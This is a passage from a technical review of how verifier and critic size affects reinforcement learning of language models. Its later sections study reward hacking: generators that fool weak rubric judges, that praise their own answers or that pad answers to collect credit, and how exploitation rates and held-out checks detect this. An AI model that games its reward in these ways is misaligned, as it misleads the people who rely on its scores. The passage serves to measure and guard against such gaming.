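Averaging helps only if the critics make different errors. If each prediction has a typical error of s, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has a typical error of s·√((1 + ρ)/2). Independent errors reduce it to 0.71s, but with a correlation of 1 it stays at s. Two critics that started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same answers behaved almost identically, so the second added little. (In older kinds of reinforcement learning, critics start from random parameters, which makes them differ from the outset.)

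The solution was to split the answers to each problem in half and train each critic on one half. With 32 answers per problem, each critic learns from 16. Training the critics on different problems would also make them differ, but one might then train on a type of question missing from the other's data. According to the paper, the resulting disagreements can make training collapse.

The comparison between one and two 1.7B critics on the 14B generator does not isolate the effect of the second critic, because the runs with two critics also used the disagreement between them to change the generator's training. The trainer ignored the 20% of tokens on which the critics agreed most, on the theory that there was little left to learn there. It also excluded the 20% with the most disagreement from the entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied wording. In tests on smaller generators, these changes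 added about 6 and 7 points of accuracy, so they may account for much of the improvement on the 14B generator. With an 8B generator, adding a second 1.7B critic clearly improved results, and adding more helped little.

When the 8B generator trained with pairs of critics in four sizes, its best score rose steadily with critic size, and the paper recommends the largest critic that fits in memory. For the 14B generator, two 4B critics gave the best results, about 3 points above GRPO on average.

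The smaller critics reduced peak memory by 20% and saved about 20 seconds per training step compared with PPO using a critic as large as the generator. The parameter counts make the memory saving plausible. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 14B generator and a 14B critic need 448 GB, while the same generator with two 4B critics needs 352 GB, or 21% less. All these runs used Qwen3 models, answers of at most about 8,000 tokens, and few random seeds.

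This threshold doesn't carry over to verifiers, because a critic that is too small fails in a different way. Suppose that 30% of the ways to continue an answer lead to a correct result. An accurate critic predicts 0.3, so a correct continuation gets an advantage of +0.7 and a wrong one −0.3. A bad critic might predict 0.9, which gives +0.1 and −0.9. The difference between correct and wrong is 1 in both cases, because R still comes from checking the final answer. What changes is the noise. The average squared advantage rises from 0.21 to 0.57, so the generator needs more samples to learn the same thing. (Strictly, this holds for the first update on each batch, and the 14B runs used each batch four times.)

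So a weak critic slows or destabilises learning, but it does not pay the generator for wrong answers, as a weak verifier can.

### Three ways to keep a verifier up to date

Three procedures update a verifier during the generator's training. *RL Tango* (2025) has the verifier write a verdict on every step of a solution. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has it judge short passages, and also trains it to distinguish the generator's passages from those of a stronger model. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a scalar reward model as the verifier, which reads the known answer along with the generator's solution.

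| Procedure | What the smaller or second model learns from | What ties it to the truth | Its size / generator's size | Was its size varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (critic) | Rewards of finished answers | Checks of the final answer | 0.6B to 8B / 4B to 14B | Yes |
| *RL Tango* | Whether its overall verdict was right | Known final answers | 7B / 7B and 1.5B / 1.5B | No |
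| Liu and colleagues | The source of each passage, and whether the final answer was right | Known final answers, plus labels from o4-mini before joint training | 1.5B / 7B and 8B / 8B | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Pairs of a correct solution and an altered, wrong copy | A rule-based check against known answers | 1.5B / 1.5B and 1.5B / 1B | No |

Only Liu and colleagues' 1.5B verifier was clearly smaller than its generator. None of the three papers reports the effect of changing only the verifier's size. They do compare updated verifiers with frozen ones, which helps show whether evidence from frozen verifiers applies to co-training.

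### Learning step verdicts from final answers

A verdict on each step shows the generator where a solution went wrong, but labels for individual steps are expensive. *RL Tango* trains its verifier without them. The verifier reads a solution, writes a short analysis and verdict for each step, and then judges the whole. It earns a reward of 1 if its overall verdict matches a check of the final answer, plus a smaller reward for following the required format. GRPO trains both the verifier and the generator.

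The generator has two sources of reward. One is the check of its final answer. The other is the step verdicts, each worth +1/K or −1/K in a solution with K steps. The advantage of a token depends on the verdicts on its own step and all later ones. Suppose a solution has four steps, and the verifier approves the first two and rejects the last two. Leaving out the normalisation, the sums are

- step 1: 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0
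- step 2: 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.25
- step 3: −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5
- step 4: −0.25

The largest penalty falls on step 3, where the solution first went wrong. The trainer then mixes the two kinds of advantage:

A = (1 − α)·A_answer + α·A_steps

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and decays towards 0.001, so the verifier influences the early search for solutions, while the known answers determine nearly all of the reward later.

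The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps, then gets one update for every three generator updates. Most solutions are wrong early in training, so the verifier quickly learned to label everything incorrect. Weighting each solution by one over the square root of its class's frequency prevented this collapse. If 10% of solutions are correct, for example, each correct solution counts three times as much as a wrong one, which reduces the imbalance between the classes from 9:1 to 3:1.

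In the main experiment, both models had 7B parameters, but the generator came from a series specialised in mathematics, so the verifier was initially weaker at maths. After 200 generator steps, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO using only final answers. The most striking result, a doubling from 10% to 20% on AIME 2025, is a difference of three problems out of 30, with one attempt at each.

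The generator also needed only 60 steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy that plain GRPO reached in 200. The saving in compute is smaller because the verifier uses compute too. By the compute formula in the earlier section, a verifier as large as the generator, with verdicts as long as the solutions, adds 50% to the generator's compute, and training the verifier adds more.

The reward does not depend on whether the step verdicts are right, so a verifier that judged the whole solution correctly and filled in the steps at random could still earn the full reward. In practice, the step verdicts improved too. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in reasoning steps, the trained verifier scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for the standard instruction-following model of the same size and series.

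The comparison with a frozen verifier used a much simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words, with 1.5B models in both roles. With the frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for the first 20 steps and finished below a generator trained without any verifier. The generator trained with an updated verifier did best. But the frozen verifier had been trained for only a few dozen steps, mainly to learn the output format. The experiment therefore shows that a barely trained verifier can do harm, but not whether a well-trained one would have fallen behind once frozen.

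### Comparing passages with a stronger model's reasoning

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison that is missing there. Their generator, a 7B model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, writes solutions thousands of tokens long. The trainer cuts each solution at natural breaks into passages of about 320 tokens. A 1.5B verifier, which they call the discriminator, answers "yes" or "no" to whether each passage is sound. The generator's reward is

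R = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (share of passages approved)

Accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 61% with passages of 320 to 800 tokens, but 57.4% with 160 tokens and 56.8% with 1,440. Very short passages often contain no error and very long ones nearly always contain one, so both give the verifier too little contrast between passages with and without errors.

The two parts of the reward have equal weight, so a correct solution never earns less than a wrong one. At worst they tie, when the verifier rejects every passage of the correct solution and approves every passage of the wrong one. The generator can still earn some reward by making wrong solutions more convincing.

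Before joint training, the verifier learns the task from passages that OpenAI's o4-mini has labelled, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no". During joint training it has two objectives:

- *Recognising the source.* As in a GAN, it should give high scores to reference passages, here written by DeepSeek-R1, and low scores to the generator's.
- *Agreeing with the final answer.* It should approve passages from solutions that end correctly and reject those from solutions that don't. This objective has half the weight.

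Both are imperfect substitutes for soundness. If a solution goes wrong only in its ninth passage, the second objective still rewards the verifier for rejecting the eight good ones before it. The first objective rewards a low score for anything the generator wrote, so the two conflict whenever the generator writes a sound passage. Adding them one at a time, with the same 1.5B verifier throughout, gave these accuracies:

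| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Final answers only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| With a frozen verifier, not trained for the task | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| With a frozen verifier, trained on o4-mini's labels | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| With an updated verifier, agreement objective only | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| With an updated verifier, source objective only | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| With an updated verifier, both objectives | 61.3% | 44.3% |

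On AIME 2024, the verifier raised accuracy by 5.0 points over training on final answers alone. Training it beforehand and then freezing it gave 2.3 of those points, and updating it during the run added the other 2.7. The pattern on AIME 2025 is similar. This is good evidence that updating a small verifier helps even after thorough preparation. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so 2.7 points is less than one problem, but Liu and colleagues averaged over many attempts.

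It is less clear that the verifier improved by getting better at finding errors. Training it to recognise DeepSeek-R1's passages helped more than the objective tied to correct answers, so part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model. This kind of training can transfer style well. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the generator with a discriminator that had learned to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's. Before training, ten experts could tell the generator's passages from Gemini's 82.3% of the time, and afterwards only 55.9%, close to guessing, although the generator had never seen Gemini's reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the generator's answers became more accurate.

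The small verifier added little time when it stopped after 128 tokens. Training took 19 hours, compared with 16 for final answers alone. Letting the verifier finish its explanations raised the total to 43 hours without improving accuracy.

In the run most relevant to whether the verifier limits the generator, the generator stopped after three passages and its only reward was the verifier's scores, with no check of the final answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 57.7% after 6 hours, slightly above the 56.3% that training on final answers achieved in 16 hours. A co-trained verifier with about a fifth of the generator's parameters can therefore supply a useful reward by itself, at least for a short run. Nobody has reported whether accuracy would have kept rising in a longer run or fallen as the generator learned to write openings that score well without leading to correct answers.

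In a second pair, both models had 8B parameters because no smaller model of that type existed. The generator gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024, compared with 7.3 for the first pair, but it came from another model family and started 10 points lower, so the larger gain is almost no evidence about the effect of verifier size.

### Updating a reward model with altered solutions

Hong and colleagues tested what happens when the verifier supplies the whole reward. They first looked at the rule-based checker Math-Verify, which accepted only 345 of 549 correct answers (63%) on a maths benchmark because it often failed to recognise answers in unusual formats. It also accepted only 15 of 549 wrong answers, so its J was about 0.60 and the answers it accepted were nearly always correct.

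Their procedure uses the rule only to choose training examples for a more flexible reward model. Each step goes as follows:

1. The generator writes 16 solutions to a problem. The reward model scores each one after reading the problem, the known answer and the solution, and GRPO updates the generator.
2. The trainer picks at random one solution that Math-Verify accepts. If there is none, the reward model gets no update from this problem.
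3. An assistant language model rewrites the solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. Math-Verify confirms that the result is wrong, and otherwise the assistant tries again.
4. The reward model trains to score the original above the altered copy, with the loss −log σ(R_original − R_altered).

The reward model had 1.5B parameters and the generators 1.5B and 1B, so the verifier was never the smaller model. Average accuracies on five maths benchmarks were:

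| Reward | 1.5B generator | 1B generator |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(Hong and colleagues print 38.9% for the 1.5B generator with the frozen reward model, but their five scores average 29.2%. Their average for the untrained generator is also slightly too high.)

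With the frozen reward model, the 1.5B generator's accuracy collapsed at around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The frozen model failed even though it was given the known answer, possibly because its input also included the whole solution. This gives the generator more room to influence the score than it would have with a verifier that compares only two short final answers.

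Updating the reward model had a far larger effect in *Cooper* than the 2.7 points in Liu and colleagues' comparison. This makes sense because Liu and colleagues' generator also earned reward for correct final answers, while the reward model in *Cooper* was the only source of reward. If this pattern holds, results with frozen verifiers are a reasonable guide to co-training when the verifier only supplements a reliable reward, but may greatly understate the benefit of co-training when the verifier supplies the whole reward.

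The updates hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on the benchmark, which was 89.4% at the start and stayed close to 89.7% throughout training. A developer who judged the two reward models by benchmark accuracy would have expected them to train equally good generators.

The reason the updates worked is unclear. The reward model never trained on the wrong solutions that it was scoring too highly, since its wrong examples were altered copies of correct solutions. The two solutions in a pair probably differ mainly near the end, so the loss trains the reward model to compare the final answer with the known one and give less weight to everything else. That could weaken many tricks at once. But if a phrase raises both scores equally, its effect cancels out in the loss, so the method may leave some tricks in place. Adding the generator's own high-scoring wrong solutions as examples would target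 those tricks directly, though Hong and colleagues did not try this.

A developer who already has a rule-based checker would gain little from the updated reward model. It beat the rule-based Math-Verify by only about half a point on both generators, and it required running a reward model and an assistant. Rounding its scores to 0 or 1 lowered average accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so scores between 0 and 1 were not the main reason for its success.

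### One model in both roles

Some developers avoid choosing a verifier size by having one model both generate and verify. The two roles share the same weights, so the size ratio is always 1. The main examples also work without known answers, so they test what happens when nothing outside the model checks the verifier's judgments.

The usual substitute for known answers is a majority vote, with the most common answer as the label. At first, the rewards are more accurate than the labels. If a label is wrong but only 30% of the answers match it, the other 70% get no reward, and most of them are probably wrong too. But training makes the answers more alike, and once 90% match the wrong label, 90% get a reward they shouldn't. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, call this the consensus trap. In their runs with a 1.7B model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while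 the share of correct labels stayed around 70%.

Their procedure uses the model's own verdicts to filter the votes:

1. Sample 32 answers and take the most common result as a provisional label.
2. Have the model check up to eight of the solutions that reached this result. Discard the problem unless more than half of the verdicts are "correct".
3. Have the model check a solution with the least common result the same number of times. Here the desired verdict is "incorrect".
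4. After each verdict of "incorrect", have the model write six revised solutions with the verdict as advice.
5. Train the model with GRPO on solutions, verdicts and revisions together.

The verifier improved, although its only training signal came from the vote. Throughout training, the filter kept about 95% of the problems with a correct label, while the share of wrong labels it let through fell from about 78% to just over 50%, so J rose from about 0.17 to 0.45. The filter probably still let through so many wrong labels because a model that repeatedly makes the same mistake is bad at detecting it.

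Pan and colleagues compared this with voting alone on four benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Voting alone | With self-verification, first attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

Without training on verdicts, the 1.7B model's first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 69.0% to 64.6%, slightly below voting alone. Keeping that training but removing the filter lowered accuracy only to 67.1%. Learning to check solutions may therefore make a model with shared weights better at solving problems, a benefit that a separate verifier could not provide. The evidence for this is thin, since the two changes had almost the same effect on another set of competition problems.

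The collapse that threatened *RL Tango* also occurred here, in a variant without equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The verifier learned to reject everything, and the generator's accuracy fell to near zero. That variant also used PPO instead of GRPO, so the imbalance may not have been the only cause. Still, anyone who trains a verifier on the generator's output should track how often the verifier accepts correct answers.

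Sharing weights saves memory, since a separate 7B verifier would need another 112 GB for training. But each token of a verdict still takes as much compute as a token of a solution, and only a third to two-fifths of the training samples were first attempts at a problem. The rest were verdicts and revisions. The developer also cannot give the verifier different weaknesses from the generator's. In the prover-verifier game, the verifier that was as large as its prover also did not become harder to fool, although those two models had separate weights.

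*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier more selectively. If at least 60% of the answers agree, they trust the vote and use it to train the verifier. If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier chooses among the most common answers, and the trainer skips the problem if none of them passes. Between 40% and 60%, they leave out the check because they found it gave almost no improvement over the vote. Here too, accuracy was much lower when the verifier was frozen, with a 4B model scoring 9.8% on AIME 2025 compared with 18.2% when the verifier was updated.

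They also trained the same models with GRPO on known answers, which gives a rough price for doing without them. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was:

| Model | Before training | Voting alone | Li and colleagues | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 31.3% | 32.7% | 42.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.1% | 38.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |

The procedure achieved 78% of the improvement from training on known answers with the 4B model and 68% with the 8B model. After an extra phase of training, the 4B model beat the model trained on known answers on three benchmarks, by an average of 2.5 points, but that model did not get the extra phase.

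The verifier accounts for only part of the improvement. The procedure also rewards correct solutions of unusual length, to keep the model from settling on one kind of solution. Without this bonus, adding the verifier raised the 4B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 8.5% to 13.5%, but slightly lowered it on two of the other four benchmarks in that test.

Li and colleagues tried four model sizes from 0.6B to 8B and concluded that larger models benefit more. The chance of finding a correct answer in 16 attempts improved more clearly at 4B and 8B, while the two smallest models got slightly worse on some benchmarks. But on a single attempt, the average gain over voting was larger at 4B (9.8 points) than at 8B (6.2). Because the generator and the verifier grew together, either could be responsible for these differences.

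## Detecting when the generator exploits the verifier

The verifier's scores usually rise during training, whether the generator is improving or exploiting the verifier. With the 4B code judge described earlier, the scores kept rising after true quality had peaked.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone isn't enough to tell whether the generator is exploiting the verifier. Suppose a verifier has accepted 1,000 answers. Whether all of them are correct or 300 are wrong, the verdicts are the same, so the updates and everything that follows from them are also the same. An alarm that uses only this record therefore goes off equally often in both cases. To detect exploitation reliably, the developer needs a reference evaluator that provides information about correctness from outside the training loop.

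The proof concerns a frozen verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the share of answers that it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q), and it falls while the reward rises if

p · (increase in q) > (1 − q) · (increase in p)

If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 49%. Moya and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case. A 0.5B generator had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

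### The exploitation rate

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, is the most detailed study of what an outside check can reveal. The main generator was a 7B Qwen2.5 model that answered medical and science questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. The verifier marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

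The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, the same pair as in the earlier cost comparison. Both stayed frozen. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the generator's answers to 300 test questions with the same rubrics.

The *exploitation rate* measures how much of the generator's latest progress is false. It considers only newly credited criteria, which the verifier accepts now but did not accept 25 steps earlier:

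exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Here is a constructed example for a question about a sprained ankle:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier 25 steps ago | Verifier now | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises resting the ankle | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Explains why raising the ankle helps | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
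| Uses words a layperson knows | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| States how long to apply ice | 4 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The new credits have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects a weight of 3, so the rate is 30%. The ice criterion doesn't count because the verifier was already making that error 25 steps ago. The panel disagrees about the layperson's words, and the formula doesn't count disputed credits as errors, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

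The rate can also rise because real progress is running out. If 100 new credits are real and 64 are false, the rate is 39%. If later only 34 are real and 64 are still false, the rate is 65%, even though the generator is finding errors no faster than before. The number of false credits is therefore worth plotting too.

### A weak and a strong verifier compared

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the panel's score for the generator trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the verifier's own score kept rising.

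The weak verifier's run also peaked and then declined on HealthBench, the independent medical benchmark from the section on costs, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The generator scored 0.214 before training, 0.293 at its peak and 0.277 at step 450, so it lost 19% of its gain rather than the quarter that the paper reports. The generator trained with the strong verifier reached 0.317 by step 300 and stayed close to that level.

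The two runs used the same generator, questions and settings, so the difference between their results is evidence that the verifier limits what the generator learns. But there was only one run per verifier, so some of the difference could be chance.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A developer working on this kind of task therefore knows roughly what to look for when reading accepted answers.

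The panel also makes mistakes. On about 3,200 expert labels per domain, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members agreed with the human experts about equally well, all with F1 scores of around 80 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong verifier's runs may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The rising trend with the weak verifier is harder to attribute to panel mistakes, because it also appears on HealthBench, where a different model applied the physicians' rubrics.

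### Larger generators and larger verifiers

In the medical runs with the weak verifier, larger generators exploited the verifier about as much and as quickly as the 7B generator. With generators of 14B and 32B parameters, the exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The larger generators nevertheless reached higher panel scores with the same verifier, so the verifier did not limit all three to the same level. The level a generator can reach with a given verifier depends partly on what it learned in pretraining. All three generators ended up with similar training rewards from the weak verifier, so those rewards did not show the difference. Nobody trained the 14B and 32B generators with the strong verifier, so it's unknown how much higher they could have scored.

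The candidates for the verifier's role show how poorly size predicts accuracy. All of them judged the 7B generator's answers before training, and their verdicts were compared with the panel's majority vote:

| Verifier | Agreement in medicine | Agreement in science | Wrongly accepted, as a share of all medical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% |
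| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% |

The 20B model was far more accurate than the 30B one and nearly as accurate as a model six times its size. A Qwen3 30B judge did well in the earlier experiments with code, so its poor result here is probably due to the task as much as the model. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a generator with the 20B verifier, although its accuracy made it the obvious small verifier to try.

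### A ceiling or slow learning

When the reference score stops rising, the verifier may be the cause, or the generator may be unable to learn more from these problems with any verifier. A control run can distinguish the two by changing only the source of the reward, using known answers or, if there are none, a much better verifier.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran this control on grade-school maths. Generators of 0.5B and 1.5B trained for at least 150 steps with frozen judges of 0.6B to 8B that didn't see the correct answer. The results for the 1.5B generator with four of its judges, together with the control, were:

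| Source of the reward | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B judge | 61% | 47% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 61% | 43% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 61% | 59% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 61% | 61% | 54% |
| Known answers | 61% | 65% | – |

On a larger test of 500 problems, training the 1.5B generator on known answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). This generator could therefore still improve, and the judges were the reason it didn't improve when trained with them. Training the 0.5B generator on known answers raised its accuracy by only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Its accuracy was also flat with the 7B judge, but without clear evidence that it could improve on known answers, there are no grounds for blaming the judge. The two generators' flat curves look the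 same, so telling these cases apart required the control with known answers.

Larger judges in the same family were harder to exploit, but even the 7B judge, almost five times the generator's size, did not help the generator improve. Judges tended to be exploited less severely when they had a higher initial *AUC*, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (rank correlation −0.69 across 12 pairs of models). The gap in ability between judge and generator was a weaker predictor, but 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations.

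Wang also found that accuracy on sampled answers can overstate progress. During training, the share of correct answers among the generator's samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. With the 3B judge, the 1.5B generator's accuracy on held-out problems rose by 23 points in 50 steps when it sampled answers according to its probabilities. Under greedy decoding, where it always chose the most likely next token, accuracy changed by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the generator more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. The same thing happened early in the runs with known answers, so it isn't a sign of exploitation. Developers should measure both kinds of accuracy on the same held-out problems.

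Learning can also stop because the verifier accepts nearly every answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a 4B generator explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program computed exactly which of the request's ten features mattered. One verifier checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision, and nearly every answer passed. As a result, 137 of 150 training steps had no differences in reward for the generator to learn from. Its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.71, while training with an exact verifier raised it to 0.87 on average. A generator that is learning slowly still gets different rewards for different answers, but when nearly every answer passes, more training with the same verifier is pointless.

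Another verifier checked whether the features cited in the explanation were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalise unnecessary features, so the generator learned to cite about eight instead of five or six. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. The explanations became slightly shorter, so checking for longer explanations would not have revealed the problem.

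A gap between the verifier's score and the true score can be harmless. When the verifier used an outdated set of rules, its scores ended up 0.3 to 0.4 below the true ones, yet the generator did as well as it did with the exact verifier. The outdated rules shifted the scores but rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher, and GRPO uses only comparisons within a group. A steady gap therefore matters less than one that grows or changes the ranking of answers to the same problem.

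### When exploitation begins

Exploitation can take a long time to appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4B generator with a 27B judge and added a bonus for a feature irrelevant to quality, such as certain words or praise for its own answer. They tracked the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the smoothed curves of both had crossed their thresholds. To reduce the influence of any one threshold, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

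Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight runs and never appeared in the other two. It started sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers, because training then reinforced the two together. A 100-step pilot would have missed most of these cases.

Whether the exploitation was visible also depended on the reference evaluator. On one dataset, a generator that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for the generator trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the self-praising generator scored higher (10.5 compared with 8.5). That judge may also reward self-praise, and a reference evaluator that shares the verifier's weaknesses will not detect the generator exploiting them.

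Keeping the reference evaluator outside the training loop is even more important when the verifier is co-trained. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied driving and robot-arm controllers that improved over several generations. After each generation, a judge decided whether to keep the new controller or return to the old one. When the driving system used its own updated critic as the judge, it kept a worse controller in every repeated run. A sealed judge that took no part in training rejected all 15 candidates. A developer who used a co-trained verifier's latest scores to pick the best checkpoint would be making the same mistake, although the systems in this study were not language models.

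*VeriFine* (2026), a training system for reasoning about physical scenes, automates the check. It retrains the judge when progress on a fixed evaluation set stalls and the judge's rewards increasingly diverge from performance on that set. A separate judge, based on human annotations, scores the fixed set. Requiring both signs is sensible because a stall alone could mean that the generator has reached its own limit.

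### Stopping without a panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore proposed the *self-internalization gap*, a measure that uses only the generator. It compares how the generator writes with and without the rubric in its prompt.

1. Show the generator a question and its rubric, and sample ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the generator gives these answers when it sees the rubric.
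3. Calculate it again for the same answers with only the question in the prompt.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over 300 questions.

Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training later raises the log-probability without the rubric to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The generator has then come closer to writing the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

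In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the end. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking or widened again, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's best score. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no sign of this difference.

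The measure also worked for the 14B and 32B generators. Stopping at its best point lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The losses are small because the panel's scores were nearly flat after their peak. The main benefit in these runs would have been saved compute, since the 7B medical run could have stopped at step 250 instead of step 475.

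Moya and colleagues' theorem rules out any guarantee that the gap will detect exploitation, because the gap comes entirely from the generator's own probabilities. The gap works here because the generator can already follow a rubric when it sees one. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice the best score it reached without the rubric after training with the weak verifier. Answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so the target didn't deteriorate. The gap would be much less informative on a hard maths problem, where knowing the criteria for a good proof doesn't enable a model to write one. The gap also doesn't show why progress has stopped, since a generator that has learned all it can would probably produce the same flat curve.

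### When the rubric is at fault

The panel applies the same rubric as the verifier. If that rubric leaves out something important, the panel's score will miss it too, and a better verifier will only apply the incomplete rubric more accurately.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by asking the three panel models to compare the trained generator with the original, once with the rubric and once without it. In medicine, even after training with the strong verifier, judges with the rubric preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of questions, and judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, the ratings given without the rubric changed as follows:

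| Quality | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The generator could raise its score by writing more, and its answers became almost three times as long. The longer answers made more claims, and some of the extra claims were wrong.

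The size of the decline depends partly on the judges' instructions for grading without the rubric, which were to count false claims and to rate a short accurate answer above a long one with several errors. Different instructions might have led to higher scores for long answers. Still, all three judges found a decline, and the loss of factual correctness is a serious fault in medical answers.

A stronger verifier reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points with the weak verifier and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, the drop shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.3. Eliminating the rest would probably require a different rubric. Only a comparison of whole answers without the old rubric, preferably by people, can show the need for a new one.

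### Audits that blame a sound verifier

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that when a verifier checks only one of several requirements, its measured accuracy on the generator's latest answers can fall even though the verifier has not failed. Suppose a maths answer must have the correct result and put it in a box. One verifier checks only for the box, but the developer measures its AUC against whether the answer meets both requirements.

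Let q be the share of failed answers that do have a box. The AUC is then

AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

The verifier is meant to check only for a box. A_own measures how well it separates successful answers from those without a box, and A_cross measures how well it separates successful answers from those with a box but a wrong result. A perfect box checker has an A_own of 1. It gives every boxed answer the same score, so its A_cross is ½ and its AUC is 1 − q/2.

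In one experiment, 16% of the failed answers before training had a box, so a checker that perfectly detected missing boxes had an AUC of 0.92. Training taught the generator to use the box almost every time, so the checker had few mistakes left to detect. Afterwards, 96% of the remaining failures had a box, and the same checker's AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

Youden's J falls even faster. The perfect checker accepts every successful answer and a share q of the failures, so its J against overall success is 1 − q, which drops from 0.84 to 0.04. This drop correctly predicts that the generator can learn little more from the box checker alone, but it doesn't mean the checker has become worse at its own task.

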